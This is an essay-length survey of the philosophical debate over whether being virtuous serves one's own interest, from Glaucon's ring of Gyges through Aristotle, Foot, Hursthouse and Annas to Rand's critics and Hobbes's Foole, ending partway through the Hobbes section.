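# Whether Self-Interest and the Interests of Others Coincide, and When a Rational Agent Would Be Virtuous

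## What the question is and how it arises

Moral philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether treating other people well is also the best way to serve one's own interests. Self-interest here means what is good for someone over their whole life, regardless of what they want at the moment. Virtue means a settled disposition to treat others honestly, fairly and kindly, even when this means giving something up. If virtue and self-interest always coincide, understanding their own interests gives a sensible person reason enough to treat others well. But if virtue sometimes requires acting against self-interest, it is hard to explain why a rational person would do so when they could cheat safely.

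### The ring of Gyges

The best-known statement of the problem comes from Plato's *Republic Book 2* (1969), a dialogue of the fourth century BC, in Paul Shorey's translation. Glaucon, a young companion of Socrates, asks him whether it is "without exception better to be just than unjust". Glaucon says that people value harmless pleasures for themselves, value health both for itself and for its results, and put up with medical treatment only for its results. Socrates puts justice in the same class as health, but Glaucon replies that most people put it in the same class as medical treatment.

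He then sets out the popular theory behind that opinion, though he says he does not believe it. On this theory, doing wrong is good for the wrongdoer, but suffering wrong is bad to a greater degree. People too weak to wrong others without being wronged themselves therefore agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. Justice is a compromise between the best condition, wronging others with impunity, and the worst, being wronged without redress. Anyone strong enough to ignore the agreement would be mad to enter it.

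Glaucon tests this theory with the story of a ring. A shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia climbs into a chasm and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When he turns its setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He says that nobody would have the strength of character to stay just, and that both men would do the same things.

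Invisibility removes sanctions, the rewards and penalties that make right conduct advantageous. Glaucon then reverses them. He imagines a just man who is whipped, racked and finally crucified because everyone believes he is wicked, and an unjust man whose perfect reputation brings him offices, marriage alliances and profits. He asks which of them is happier. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus then rules out an appeal to the gods. The same poets who promise divine rewards for justice also teach that prayers and sacrifices sway the gods, so a successful thief can buy pardon with what he stole.

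The ring story combines a prediction that anybody with the ring would steal with an evaluation that the thief would be better off. Glaucon's imagined speakers assert both when they say that every man believes injustice more profitable "and believes truly". But the prediction could be right even if the evaluation is wrong, since everyone might be mistaken about their own good. Plato's answer, that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it, disputes the evaluation. Glaucon gives no evidence for the prediction beyond the story.

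Many later writers relied on the afterlife to reconcile morality with self-interest. According to *Sacrifice Regained*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Roger Crisp's history of British moral philosophy from Hobbes to Bentham, Francis Hutcheson and Samuel Clarke admitted, very reluctantly, that the two might conflict in this world. David Hume did not appeal to an afterlife, and so allowed that morality could demand real sacrifices. Few philosophers of the period or of antiquity held this view, though most people would call it common sense.

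### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that virtue benefits the virtuous person can mean several things. The strongest version, the harmony claim, is that people's interests, properly understood, never conflict. The coincidence thesis is that acting virtuously is always what best serves the agent. The character claim is weaker. It is that having a virtuous character serves a person over a whole life, even if some of the acts that flow from it do not.

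The harmony claim looks false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives the example of two people who would each gain by going to a hockey game with one seat left. Their interests conflict, and more information would not change that. The coincidence thesis could still be true. It might be best for each of them to queue honestly and accept the result, because anyone who pushed in would lose more than they gained from the game.

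An example with made-up numbers shows how the character claim can be true when the other two are false. A client overpays a bookkeeper by $500 and will never notice. Only one of them can have the money, so their interests conflict. She returns it, tells no one, and is $500 poorer. If money is all that is at stake, the virtuous act did not serve her. But she got her job because she is honest. Her employer asked people who had known her for years, and hired her over a rival they trusted less, at $20,000 a year more than she could have earned elsewhere. After ten years, she has earned an extra $200,000 because of her character, far more than the $500 she gave up.

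The example assumes that she could not have had the reputation while being ready to pocket the $500. If she could have, the best character for her would be honesty with a few well-chosen exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that someone who acts for long enough as if others matter will usually win their cooperation, whatever the real motive, and that in many situations other people cannot see the motive and do not care about it. Much of the later debate is about how far this is true.

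Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, distinguishes acts from character. He argues that the acts people morally ought to perform are seldom in their own interest, but that some degree of moral motivation is plausibly an indispensable part of most people's good, because a life without it is likely to be petty and impoverished. His argument about acts relies, as he says, on an exceptionally demanding view of morality, so it does not show that ordinary honesty is seldom in a person's interest.

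How could self-interest give someone a reason to care about other people for their own sake? In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz compares this to trying to acquire a taste for vegetables out of concern for one's health. Caring about others gives a person more to live for, so even a purely self-interested person has a reason to cultivate that concern. But the person benefits only if the concern becomes an end in itself, and it can then conflict with the interests it was meant to serve. A character worth having can therefore lead a person to make sacrifices.

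### What people aim at and what they have reason to do

One quick way to dismiss the whole subject is to say that people only ever aim, ultimately, at their own good. This claim is called psychological egoism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* stresses that the claim is an empirical one about the motives people have and implies nothing about the motives they should have. The article also notes that few major philosophers have explicitly held the view. Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham are the two usually named.

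The standard counterexample to psychological egoism is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist can answer that he did it to escape a lifetime of guilt. That may be true of some soldiers, but nothing suggests it is true of all of them, and feeling guilty may require caring about doing right. An egoist can also answer that the soldier must have been serving himself because he did what he most wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes the theory trivially true. It also makes him just as self-interested as a soldier who pushes somebody else onto the grenade.

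The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues found that people who feel more empathy for someone in need help more. Batson then tested selfish explanations one at a time. If helpers merely wanted to end their own distress, an easy way to leave should have reduced helping among those with high empathy, but it did not. Their helping also did not fall when they believed that nobody would know what they had done, or when they were led to expect less guilt if they refused. Critics wondered whether the subjects really believed that leaving the room would end their distress, but a later experiment designed to meet that worry favoured Batson. The secrecy experiment is a very mild version of Glaucon's ring, and its result goes against his prediction, although the temptation to refuse a stranger help is much smaller than the temptation to seize a kingdom. A weaker view, something like Gregory Kavka's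 "predominant egoism", remains defensible. It holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly when they give up little and others gain a lot, or for the sake of family, friends and favourite causes.

Rational egoism holds that a person has most reason to do what is best for themselves. Unlike psychological egoism, it is not a claim about motives, so experiments on motives cannot refute it. Someone who gives up a fortune to keep a promise shows that people can act against their own interest, but not whether doing so is rational. That question remains if psychological egoism is false. It even becomes more important, because there would be little point in asking whether sacrifice is ever rational if people were incapable of it.

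One competitor to rational egoism is the instrumental theory of rationality, which holds that people have most reason to do whatever best satisfies their preferences. Those preferences may include the welfare of others, so a devoted parent or a committed philanthropist can rationally make a sacrifice. But the theory doesn't show why someone who lacks such preferences should do the same, and, as Schmidtz says, it leaves open whether a person who set them aside for a moment would find any reason to want them back.

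### What counts as a person's good

Whether virtue benefits the virtuous person also depends on what a good life consists of. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the one with the best balance of pleasure over pain. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

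Suppose a broker steals $50,000 from a client's estate, is never found out, and spends the money on things he enjoys. According to hedonism, whether the theft benefited him depends only on how he feels. It was good for him if he sleeps well, though it may have been bad for him if he lies awake worrying.

On desire theories, the answer depends on what the broker wants. Parfit describes a version, the Success Theory, that counts only desires about one's own life and whether they are in fact fulfilled. Suppose the broker strongly wants to be loved for the man he really is, but his wife loves a man she believes to be honest. Even if he never thinks about it, he does not have what he wanted, and his life is worse in that respect. A broker without any such desire loses nothing. Parfit's extreme case is a man who knows all the alternatives and most prefers to cause other people as much pain as he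 can without being detected. On the Success Theory, that would be the best life for him. Parfit thinks that many will be unable to accept this, and he reports that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, abandoned a similar account in favour of what a person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

On an objective list theory, the theft can be bad for the broker even if he is content. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include moral goodness, knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. If moral goodness belongs on the list, the broker has lost something by stealing. But the $50,000 can also help him gain other goods on the list, by paying for an education or for years at home with his children. An objective list would therefore support the coincidence thesis only if moral goodness outweighed everything that a fraud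 could buy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* leaves open whether being morally good is good for the person who is good. The companion entry on egoism is more sceptical, saying it seems implausible to insist that a man's welfare "really" lies in helping others if his preferences all favour ignoring their plight and rest on no false beliefs. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the broker's life and still disagree about whether he ended up better off.

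### Why mutual self-interest can leave everyone worse off

Even if money measures each person's good, people who each pursue their own interest can all end up worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose to show heads or tails.

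| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows heads** | A gains $2, B gains $2 | A loses $3, B gains $3 |
| **A shows tails** | A gains $3, B loses $3 | A gains $1, B gains $1 |

If B shows heads, A gets $2 for heads and $3 for tails. If B shows tails, A loses $3 with heads and gains $1 with tails. Tails is better for A by $1 in the first case and $4 in the second, so A does not need to guess what B will do. If *p* is the probability that B shows heads, A gets an average of 5*p* − 3 dollars from heads and 2*p* + 1 dollars from tails. Tails is therefore better by 4 − 3*p* dollars, which is never less than $1. B is in the same position, so both show tails and collect $1 each, although they could have had $2 each if both had shown heads.

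Neither player has miscalculated. Promising beforehand to show heads would not help unless breaking the promise carried some penalty, because the payoffs would be the same when they came to choose. Playing the same partner repeatedly can change the calculation, since a cheat then risks losing gains in later rounds. Gauthier contrasts this with a game in which both players win if their coins match, and win more if both show heads. In that game, self-interest leads both players to show heads. He adds that egoism does not cause this problem in a perfectly competitive market, where everyone takes prices as fixed.

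The result does not depend on selfishness in the ordinary sense. Gauthier counts as an egoist anyone who maximizes their own values, when those values have no necessary link with other people's. The values need not concern the person's own happiness. Two fundraisers for rival charities, each indifferent to the other's cause, could end up with the same result.

What the players care about can change which choice is better, though. Suppose that cheating a partner who showed heads would trouble A's conscience as much as losing $1.50. Showing tails against heads is then worth $1.50 to A, less than the $2 for showing heads, so A is not tempted to exploit a trusting partner. But A still does better showing tails against someone who will show tails. A conscience does not protect A from being exploited by the person Hume described as a knave, who generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever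 it is profitable and safe.

### Five answers

Eudaimonists hold that the virtues are needed for a flourishing human life or are part of one, and *Egoism and altruism* (Kraut, 1998) describes an ancient form of egoism on which a person's good consists largely or even exclusively in acting virtuously. A more worldly position is that fair dealing is in a person's interest because people trust the honest and keep doing business with them, and retaliate against cheats. Gauthier argues that it is in a person's interest to have the character of someone who would not cheat, even when cheating would benefit them. Sidgwick concluded that duty and interest can diverge, and that when they do, reason supports both and provides no way to rank them. Others, including the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard, think it is a mistake to look for a personal benefit at all, because the reason to help a drowning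 child has nothing to do with what the rescuer gets out of it.

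## The view that virtue is part of one's own good

Eudaimonists dispute Glaucon's account of what the thief with the ring gains. Their name comes from *eudaimonia*, the Greek word for a life that goes well as a whole, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". They hold that such a life requires the virtues, which can mean either of two things. The instrumental claim is that virtue causes a good life, much as exercise causes good health. The constitutive claim is that virtue is part of a good life, as many people think friendship is. The difference matters because a ring of invisibility removes many of the effects of injustice, but the thief who uses it is still unjust.

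### Plato's ordered soul

Plato's answer to Glaucon takes up much of the rest of the *Republic*. He divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that gets angry and cares about honour. In a just person, reason rules, spirit supports it, and the appetites stay within the limits that reason sets. In an unjust person, the parts fight each other. Plato compares justice in the soul to health in the body, and by the end of Book 4 Glaucon agrees that no amount of wealth or power makes life worth living with a ruined soul. Book 9 adds a portrait of the tyrant, who has done everything the owner of the ring would do. He has no friends, and his own worst desires control him, as they would even if he could become invisible.

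Glaucon had asked about justice in the ordinary sense, such as not stealing, but Plato's argument is about having an ordered soul. To connect the two, Plato asserts that someone with an ordered soul would never embezzle a deposit of gold, rob a temple or break an oath. That is plausible if people steal only because their appetites are out of control.

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, granted everything Plato said about the misery of a disordered soul but replied that a rational egoist has an ordered soul too. The egoist controls all his impulses, including his sympathy for others, so that none of them makes him give up a greater satisfaction. If he had Gyges' ring, he would steal modest sums at long intervals and invest them. The choice is therefore between an order governed by self-love and one governed by conscience. Conscience would bring more happiness only if enjoying a clear conscience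 and avoiding the pains of a guilty one outweighed everything that duty requires people to give up.

Sidgwick doubted that moral feelings make virtue coincide with self-interest for most people. Soldiers have gone to a certain and painful death when they could have avoided it with little or no damage to their reputations. This was always in their interest only if guilt would have made the rest of their lives worthless. Sidgwick allowed that people with unusually refined moral feelings might be happier if they devoted themselves entirely to virtue, even though it would sometimes lead them to act imprudently. But he thought most people care more about pleasure, power, affection or their work.

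Sidgwick was measuring happiness by pleasure and pain. His reply is very strong on that measure, but Aristotle had a different one.

### Aristotle on function and friendship

Aristotle thought that knowing what is good for a thing requires knowing what things of its kind characteristically do. A good eye sees well, and a good warhorse gallops, carries its rider and stands its ground before the enemy. Human beings characteristically live by reason, and the virtues enable them to do it well. He concluded that the human good consists in a lifetime of rational activity in accordance with virtue.

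*The Reward of Virtue* (Stoner 2011) reviews the standard objections. Peter Glassen objected in 1957 that Aristotle had confused the goodness *of* a thing with what is good *for* it. Christine Korsgaard illustrated the point with a warhorse too skittish for anyone to manage, which would be a bad warhorse but might end up living free, far from any battlefield, and so be better off. One can reply that riders gave the warhorse its job, whereas living by reason is a human being's own way of life. But Aristotle still has to show that reasoning well includes being fair, since a careful thief also reasons well.

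Aristotle's account of friendship partly supports this view. He says nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. In the best kind of friendship, each person loves the other for the other's own sake, and the friend becomes "another self". Badhwar (1997), in *Self-Interest and Virtue*, traces one of Aristotle's arguments for friendship's value: it is pleasant to perceive a good life, and people can observe a friend better than they can observe themselves. Someone who sees other people only as sources of profit cannot have a friendship of this kind, even if they never find out, because he does not care about them for their own sake.

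This gives everyone a reason to care about somebody, but not a reason to be honest with strangers. Richard Joyce, in a chapter of Bloomfield's *Morality and Self-Interest* (2008), points out that most wrongdoers are loyal to their friends and family but willing to harm outsiders. A mafia hit man may kill out of loyalty to the head of the family, or even love.

### Virtue as a good bet

In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that justice must benefit the just person if it is a virtue at all. She thought that people need the virtues much as they need the use of their hands and eyes, whatever else they want. A single just act may be bad for the person who does it. But someone who is prepared to cheat whenever it is safe must be constantly vigilant to hide this from everyone around him. He also cannot be just only when it suits him, because a person who abandons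 justice whenever it goes against his interests was not just to begin with.

Foot later decided that this argument had failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, her reason was that a just person must be ready to act against their own interests. Gavin Lawrence replied that she had already allowed for this, since she had claimed only that justice serves a person's interests in general. He is right that she was defending having a just character, not each just act. But that leaves open why a just person should do a just act that will ruin them.

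Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), makes the more cautious claim that the virtues are the only reliable bet for a flourishing life. She compares this to a doctor's advice to stop smoking and exercise, which is right for someone who wants to be healthy even though it doesn't guarantee a long life and some heavy smokers reach ninety. Her claim can likewise be true even though an honest person may die young because of their honesty and some wicked people do well. As evidence, she notes that parents who love their children bring them up to be honest and generous partly for the children's own sake. She also relies on what Metapsychology's review of *On Virtue Ethics* calls "the smile factor", an informal judgement of how happy people seem. It would take studies of virtue and happiness to show whether the bet is as good as she thinks.

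The bet is much less attractive to the owner of the ring. He is like a patient whose test results show that tobacco cannot hurt him. General advice makes sense for people who do not know whether they will be lucky, but he knows that he will be. He also no longer needs most of the vigilance that Foot described. He might still suffer inner effects such as remorse or loneliness, but these vary from person to person.

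Hursthouse can reply that nobody can temporarily suspend a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes honesty as a trait that "goes all the way down", unlike a habit such as drinking tea. This explains why an honest shepherd would not seduce the queen or seize the throne, but it does not show that he is better off for being honest.

### Virtue as part of the good

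The claim that virtue is part of one's own good is a better response to the ring of Gyges. If being just is part of living well, the shepherd makes his life worse in that respect when he kills the king, whether or not anyone sees him.

Julia Annas, also writing in Bloomfield's collection, defends this claim by distinguishing two ways of thinking about flourishing. A substantive account defines it without mentioning virtue, for instance as being very rich and having "a trophy spouse". Nobody thought that fairness was a good way to get those things, she says, and a sensible eudaimonist should not try to prove that it is. A formal account says only that flourishing is a person's final end. If people keep asking why they are doing something, their answers become broader until they reach something like "so that my life goes well". Almost everyone has such an end, but people disagree about what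 it consists of. The eudaimonist proposes that it consists at least partly in living virtuously. Annas stresses that flourishing in this sense is the activity of living one's life, not a state like feeling pleased.

If virtue is only one good among many, though, a kingdom could outweigh it, just as on an objective list. Annas describes a stronger view, which she attributes to Aristotle, that no life flourishes without virtue. The murderous shepherd then does not flourish, but neither does Glaucon's just man on the rack, since Aristotle dismissed as nonsense the idea that such a man could be happy. Glaucon asked which of the two was happier, and knowing that neither flourishes does not settle that. The Stoic view that virtue alone is enough for happiness does answer him, but most people find it incredible that torture makes no difference to how well someone's life is going. The Routledge Encyclopedia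 of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998) reads Aristotle himself as holding that a person's *eudaimonia* consists only in exercising the virtues. If so, injustice can never add to it.

The eudaimonist also needs a reason to think that virtue belongs in a good life. Foot offered one in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argued that the standards of goodness for a living thing come from the way its species lives. As Stoner recounts, an oak is tall and heavy and cannot bend in the wind like a reed, so it needs deep, sturdy roots, and one with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so something is wrong with a wolf that eats its share but does not join the hunt. Human beings depend on being able to trust one another, so something is wrong with a person who has no regard for promises.

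Stoner doubts that nature supplies such standards. If a villain poisoned all the groundwater, only oaks with shallow roots would survive, and it is unclear which oaks would then be good. Evolution could supply a standard on which whatever helps an organism reproduce is good, but nobody judges people that way. Glassen's objection also applies to the wolf, which may be a bad wolf but gets the meat without risking a kick from an elk. Foot needs a further argument to get from being a good human being to having a good life.

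### Self-respect

Bloomfield tries to supply that step in his own chapter, "Why It's Bad to Be Bad". He argues that nobody can be happy without self-respect, and that people who wrong others cannot have it.

Bloomfield takes the hardest case, a man who always grabs as much as he can, treats other people as tools and never gets caught. This man either believes that he has a worth his victims lack, or he does not. If he does, he needs a reason. "Because I am me" fails, since everyone can say that. "Because I am clever" also fails, because illness or old age could take his cleverness away, and he would surely resent being treated as he now treats the slow-witted. If he does not think himself special, he has to avoid comparing how he treats others with how he treats himself. Bloomfield concludes that in either case, what the man takes for self-respect depends on self-deception. He adds that the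 man shares his humanity with his victims, so his contempt for theirs is also contempt for his own. Bloomfield thinks that lesser wrongs do less of the same damage.

The point about shared humanity looks weak, since a general who despises a deserter does not despise himself just because they are both soldiers. The rest of the argument is better, but it is about a very unusual person. Joyce replies that most people who do wrong have no theory of their own superiority. They cheat slightly on their taxes or are rude to a taxi driver, and they usually think what they did was not really bad. Everyone compartmentalizes, and a little of this seems harmless.

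Joyce also asks why the self-deception should harm the wrongdoer. Obvious self-deception often gets people into trouble, but self-deception that only a philosopher can detect, after two thousand years of argument, may not have the usual bad effects. Bloomfield answers that the wrongdoer is like someone who has bought a fake, and that he also misses the satisfaction of living well and the pleasure of seeing himself and others as they are. Joyce replies that getting away with something is satisfying too, and that some people who have felt both satisfactions may prefer it. So Bloomfield has a good argument for people who want to deserve their own good opinion of themselves, but less to offer someone who is happy without deserving it.

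### Does the eudaimonist merely redefine "interest"?

The fraudulent broker could object that by his interest he means money, comfort and time with his children, and that eudaimonists have won the argument by using "interest" to mean something else. The philosopher John McDowell raised a related problem for readers who think Aristotle justified virtue by self-interest. According to Gardiner's *Aristotle, egoism and the virtuous person's point of view*, McDowell thought that such a justification needs standards of a desirable life that virtuous and non-virtuous people could both accept in advance, and that no such standards exist.

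Gardiner thinks that McDowell asks for too much. A standard can be correct even if some people's false beliefs prevent them from recognising it, and perhaps people can see what is good for them only after they have become virtuous. But Gardiner argues that anyone who makes this defence has to show that what the virtuous person now calls her interests can be recognised as interests for reasons beyond her moral opinions, and that they are what justifies her conduct. Otherwise it is simpler to say that becoming virtuous changed what she wants, and that the reason to be fair is just a moral reason, which he finds more plausible.

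Slote (1997), in *The Virtue in Self-Interest*, tries to meet this demand by starting with ordinary goods. A glutton who is never in the least satisfied gets pleasure from his foie gras, but Slote says the pleasure does him no good, because a person needs some moderation to benefit from pleasure. The argument is not circular, because Slote thinks moderation is admirable in itself, whether or not it makes anyone's life better. This is a promising way to connect virtue with goods that everyone recognises. But Slote claims only that a person must not be totally immoderate, and Sidgwick's controlled egoist easily meets that condition.

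Annas replies that the critics' own standard is not neutral. When people disagree about whether a man ruined his life by doing the right thing, they do not consult an agreed list of what makes a life go well. Brad Hooker had proposed a test that compares two people with wretched lives: Upright, who has been virtuous, and Unscrupulous, who has not. Hooker thinks it obvious that we would not feel sorrier for Unscrupulous, which suggests that he did not miss out on anything by lacking virtue. Annas asks who "we" are, because upright and unscrupulous people may well give different answers. She is right that the test cannot settle the matter, but her reply also leaves the eudaimonist without a neutral test.

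### Contented wrongdoers

Some wicked people seem to enjoy life. Bernard Williams wrote of horrible people who, judged by "the bright eye and the gleaming coat", are "dangerously flourishing". Annas notes that Williams went on to wonder whether such people exist or whether others merely imagine them.

Aristotle says in one passage that vicious people are in conflict with themselves and hate themselves, and in another that vice is unaware of itself. Badhwar suggests that he was either undecided or describing different sorts of people. She also draws on accounts of gangsters who see insults everywhere and live under bosses who punish disloyalty with torture and murder. Yet one of these gangsters, Lefty Ruggiero, says of his life, "Who wouldn't want to be a wiseguy?" And a broker who has committed one quiet fraud has much less to fear than a gangster does.

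Hursthouse never claimed that virtue guarantees a good life, so contented wrongdoers refute her only if they are common. The constitutive claim, that virtue is part of one's own good, is not about how people feel, so contented wrongdoers do not refute it however common they are. For the same reason, eudaimonists cannot cite the misery of the wicked to prove it.

### The charge of selfishness

Thomas Hurka makes the opposite complaint, that eudaimonists care too much about the agent's own good. If a woman helps a stranger ultimately because it will make her own life better, her motive is self-indulgent and she is not really virtuous. If she has to put her own flourishing out of her mind to act well, then the theory works only when people do not think about it.

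Annas replies that a person who aims to flourish by living virtuously is aiming to be fair and generous, so her attention is on other people. She flourishes by caring about their good and acting for its sake. As she becomes more virtuous, she thinks less about her own flourishing, just as a trained pianist stops thinking about technique, but she can recover the thought when she needs to explain to a child why honesty matters. She is concerned with living her own life well because it is the only life she can live.

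This is a good answer about motives, but it doesn't explain what makes wrongdoing wrong. Joyce imagines an SS guard who herds children into a gas chamber. He argues that if the act were wrong because it harmed the guard, the guard would be its main victim and might make amends by taking a relaxing holiday. Joyce's target is the view that wrongness simply is harm to oneself, which he acknowledges Bloomfield does not hold. A eudaimonist can say that the guard's act is wrong because of what he does to the children, and that his life is a bad one because he does such things. His own good then explains only why he would not have been worse off overall for sparing them, not why he should have spared them. H. A. Prichard thought that even this explanation answered a question nobody should have asked.

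### What to say to someone who disagrees

Foot's last attempt at the problem appears in O'Hear's *Moral Philosophy*, a collection of lectures. Her example is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who wrote to his parents in February 1944 that he and a friend were going to die because they had refused to join the SS. Foot says that a theory of rationality based on self-interest "cannot deal honestly" with his case if it equates a person's good with happiness or satisfaction.

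Someone who accepts a stronger form of the constitutive claim can add that the boy, though he lost a great deal, did not give up a good life, because a life in the SS would not have been one. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot had written that similar prisoners sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another. A person who sees things this way can grieve over what they have lost by being honest without thinking that they would have been better off as a cheat.

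Bloomfield thinks an argument like his can persuade people such as Glaucon, who want to know how to live and have not made up their minds. He is less hopeful about people already committed to taking whatever they can get. Aristotle did not address such people, and lectured to students whose upbringing had given them some love of what is fine.

In a 1972 article, Foot had denied that a person has reason to act justly when both desire and self-interest are against it. An argument by the American philosopher Warren Quinn changed her mind. Quinn asked why practical rationality, which people treat as a kind of master virtue, would be so important if the rational act could be a disgraceful one. Foot concluded that a theory is faulty if it implies that the farm boy was irrational.

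That gives people who admire the farm boy a reason to stop trying to show that he profited. But it gives a man with the ring no reason to take it off if he does not mind being disgraceful. He can accept being called irrational and keep the kingdom. An argument that might persuade him has to start from things he already wants, such as money, safety and the cooperation of other people.

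## The view that fair dealing pays because of how others respond

People get most of their money, safety and help from other people, who can refuse to deal with a cheat. Many writers have therefore argued that an egoist who understood his own interests would treat others fairly, whatever the state of his soul. To support this, economists since Adam Smith have pointed to competition between traders, the novelist Ayn Rand to an account of what rational people's interests are, and Thomas Hobbes to the danger of losing one's allies.

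### Self-interest in a competitive market

Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish economist, wrote of an "invisible hand" that leads people who seek only their own gain to benefit society without intending to. If a baker can make a loaf for $2 and sells it for $3 to a customer who would pay up to $4, each gains $1, and neither has to care about the other. Trade continues until no two people could both gain from another exchange. Economists call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

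This result depends on demanding conditions. There must be so many buyers and sellers that nobody can influence prices, and they must know what things cost. All exchanges must be voluntary and affect only the people who make them. Gauthier explains that the coin game's dilemma cannot arise in such a market because a baker who takes the price of bread as fixed does not have to guess what anyone else is planning.

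Gauthier thinks most of social life is not like this. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river keeps the profit, while people downstream bear most of the cost. A flood wall protects neighbours who refused to pay for it as well as those who paid. He quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin's remark that the prisoner's dilemma is "the back of the Invisible Hand".

Even a perfect market would not show that honesty is in a trader's interest, because the theory rules out theft and fraud by assuming that exchanges are voluntary and that buyers know what they are getting. A baker who could put chalk in the flour unnoticed would make more money. A perfect market also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. The customer would still rather pay $2.10 for the loaf, and the baker would rather charge $3.90. A market can be Pareto-optimal even if someone with nothing to sell starves, because feeding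 him would make someone else worse off.

### Rand on the interests of rational people

Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist, accepted a much bolder version of the harmony claim, that rational people have no conflicts of interest. Her philosophy, Objectivism, holds that people ought to pursue their own interests and must never violate one another's rights. According to Econlib (2011), an Objectivist can always do both only if violating others' rights never promotes a person's rational self-interest.

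Two men who apply for the same job seem to have conflicting interests. Rand, in *The "Conflicts" of Men's Interests*, replies that wanting the job does not make it good for either man to have it. A rational man judges his interests over a lifetime and thinks about what makes his goals possible. The job exists only because a business exists, and she argues that a business that could never find more than one applicant for a job would have to close, so the competition is in both men's interest even though one of them loses this time. A rational man also wants only what he can earn. If the employer chooses sensibly, the winner has earned the job and the loser has lost nothing that was his. The loser can look for another job, since the amount of wealth and the number of jobs are not fixed.

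Rand says the same about two men in love with one woman, arguing that the rejected man could not have had what the other man earned. Rand limits all of this to rational people in a free society, where people can avoid the irrational.

Rand is right that many apparent conflicts look different over a lifetime. But an arrangement can benefit two people even though one of its outcomes benefits only one of them. A man who loses a job to another applicant is better off in a world with employers than in one without them, but he would have been better off still if he had got the job. Suppose the two applicants are equally good and the employer tosses a coin. They hope for opposite results, and neither is mistaken. Rand could reply that nobody has an interest in what he has not earned, but then her claim is no longer about how well each man's life goes.

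Her ethics could survive this objection, since honesty might still be best for both men, as it might for the two hockey fans. She needs the claim that using force or fraud is never in a person's interest.

### The prudent predator

A prudent predator is an egoist who robs or cheats others only when the gain is large and the risk is small. The philosopher Michael Huemer discussed such predators in *Egoism and Prudent Predation* (2004). Rand thought that people who live by looting destroy themselves, and cited "any criminal or any dictatorship" as evidence.

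Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, answers that many looters live out a normal lifespan. They depend on productive people as a tribe of hunters depends on buffalo, and hunting is a good strategy as long as the herd lasts. In Cato Unbound's *Why Ayn Rand?* (2010), he adds that Objectivists must believe almost nobody has ever gained by violating another person's rights, and that arguments for this belief are hard to find.

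The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) also argues that a few predators can survive in a society of producers, though nobody would survive for long if most people preyed on one another. Rand sometimes acknowledged this, and described such people as "hitch-hiking" on others. Stalin and Mao kept themselves alive and in power through terror and bribery, and their subordinates were in much more danger than they were.

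Objectivists usually reply by describing the predator's state of mind. Rand thought that a deceiver lives in fear of discovery, depends on his victims remaining fools, and constantly struggles to suppress what he knows. According to New Ideal's *Tara Smith Defends Ayn Rand's Morality of Selfishness on Philosophy Podcast*, the Objectivist philosopher Tara Smith similarly thinks that behaviour like that of the fraudsters Bernie Madoff and Sam Bankman-Fried leads to misery.

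That may be true of the cheats we know about, but they are a biased sample. We know about Madoff because his fraud collapsed. We can't cite a man who stole once, told no one and stopped, because we don't know who he is.

The Objective Standard's *Virtue and the Realization of Human Life* (2010) offers another reply, that virtue is both a means to a human life and part of one. It argues that a parasite may survive, but he lives by force rather than reason, so his life is less than fully human. The article compares how confident and secure Thomas Edison and Al Capone were in their lives, but Capone was hardly prudent. The claim that virtue is part of a good life is the same one eudaimonists make, and it gives no new reason to be virtuous to someone who wants money and safety.

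Eric Mack, who admires Rand's individualism, calls a common Objectivist move "the Shuffle". Her followers say that human survival requires people to be rational and productive, but they shift between treating this as a causal claim and treating it as a conceptual claim about what counts as human survival. Predators who live to old age are counterexamples to the causal claim. They don't refute the conceptual claim, but a predator can then ask why he should want that kind of survival.

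Objectivists have a better case for saying that small kindnesses benefit the person who does them. The Objective Standard's *Egoism, Benevolence, and Generosity* gives the example of a skier who takes a minute to collect a fallen stranger's skis. The stranger might turn out to be an executive who offers the skier a job. Suppose that the minute is worth 50 cents to the skier, and that one such favour in 10,000 leads to a job worth an extra $20,000. The favour is then worth $2 on average, four times the value of the minute. But this is only a reason to be pleasant when it takes little effort and people notice. Examples like this cannot show that honesty always serves one's interest, as the essay also claims, because a swindler can be pleasant to strangers too.

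### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes had discussed the prudent predator three centuries earlier, in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651; Standard Ebooks edition) called "Of Other Laws of Nature". He thought that people without a government live in a state of war, and that it is rational for them to escape it by making and keeping covenants, or binding agreements. A character called the Foole objects that there is no such thing as justice. He argues that everyone is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so it is reasonable to keep a covenant when that is beneficial and to break it when it is not. The Foole thinks the case for breaking one is clearest when the prize would put a man beyond other people's power, as a kingdom would, so he recommends what Glaucon's shepherd did even to someone without a magic ring.

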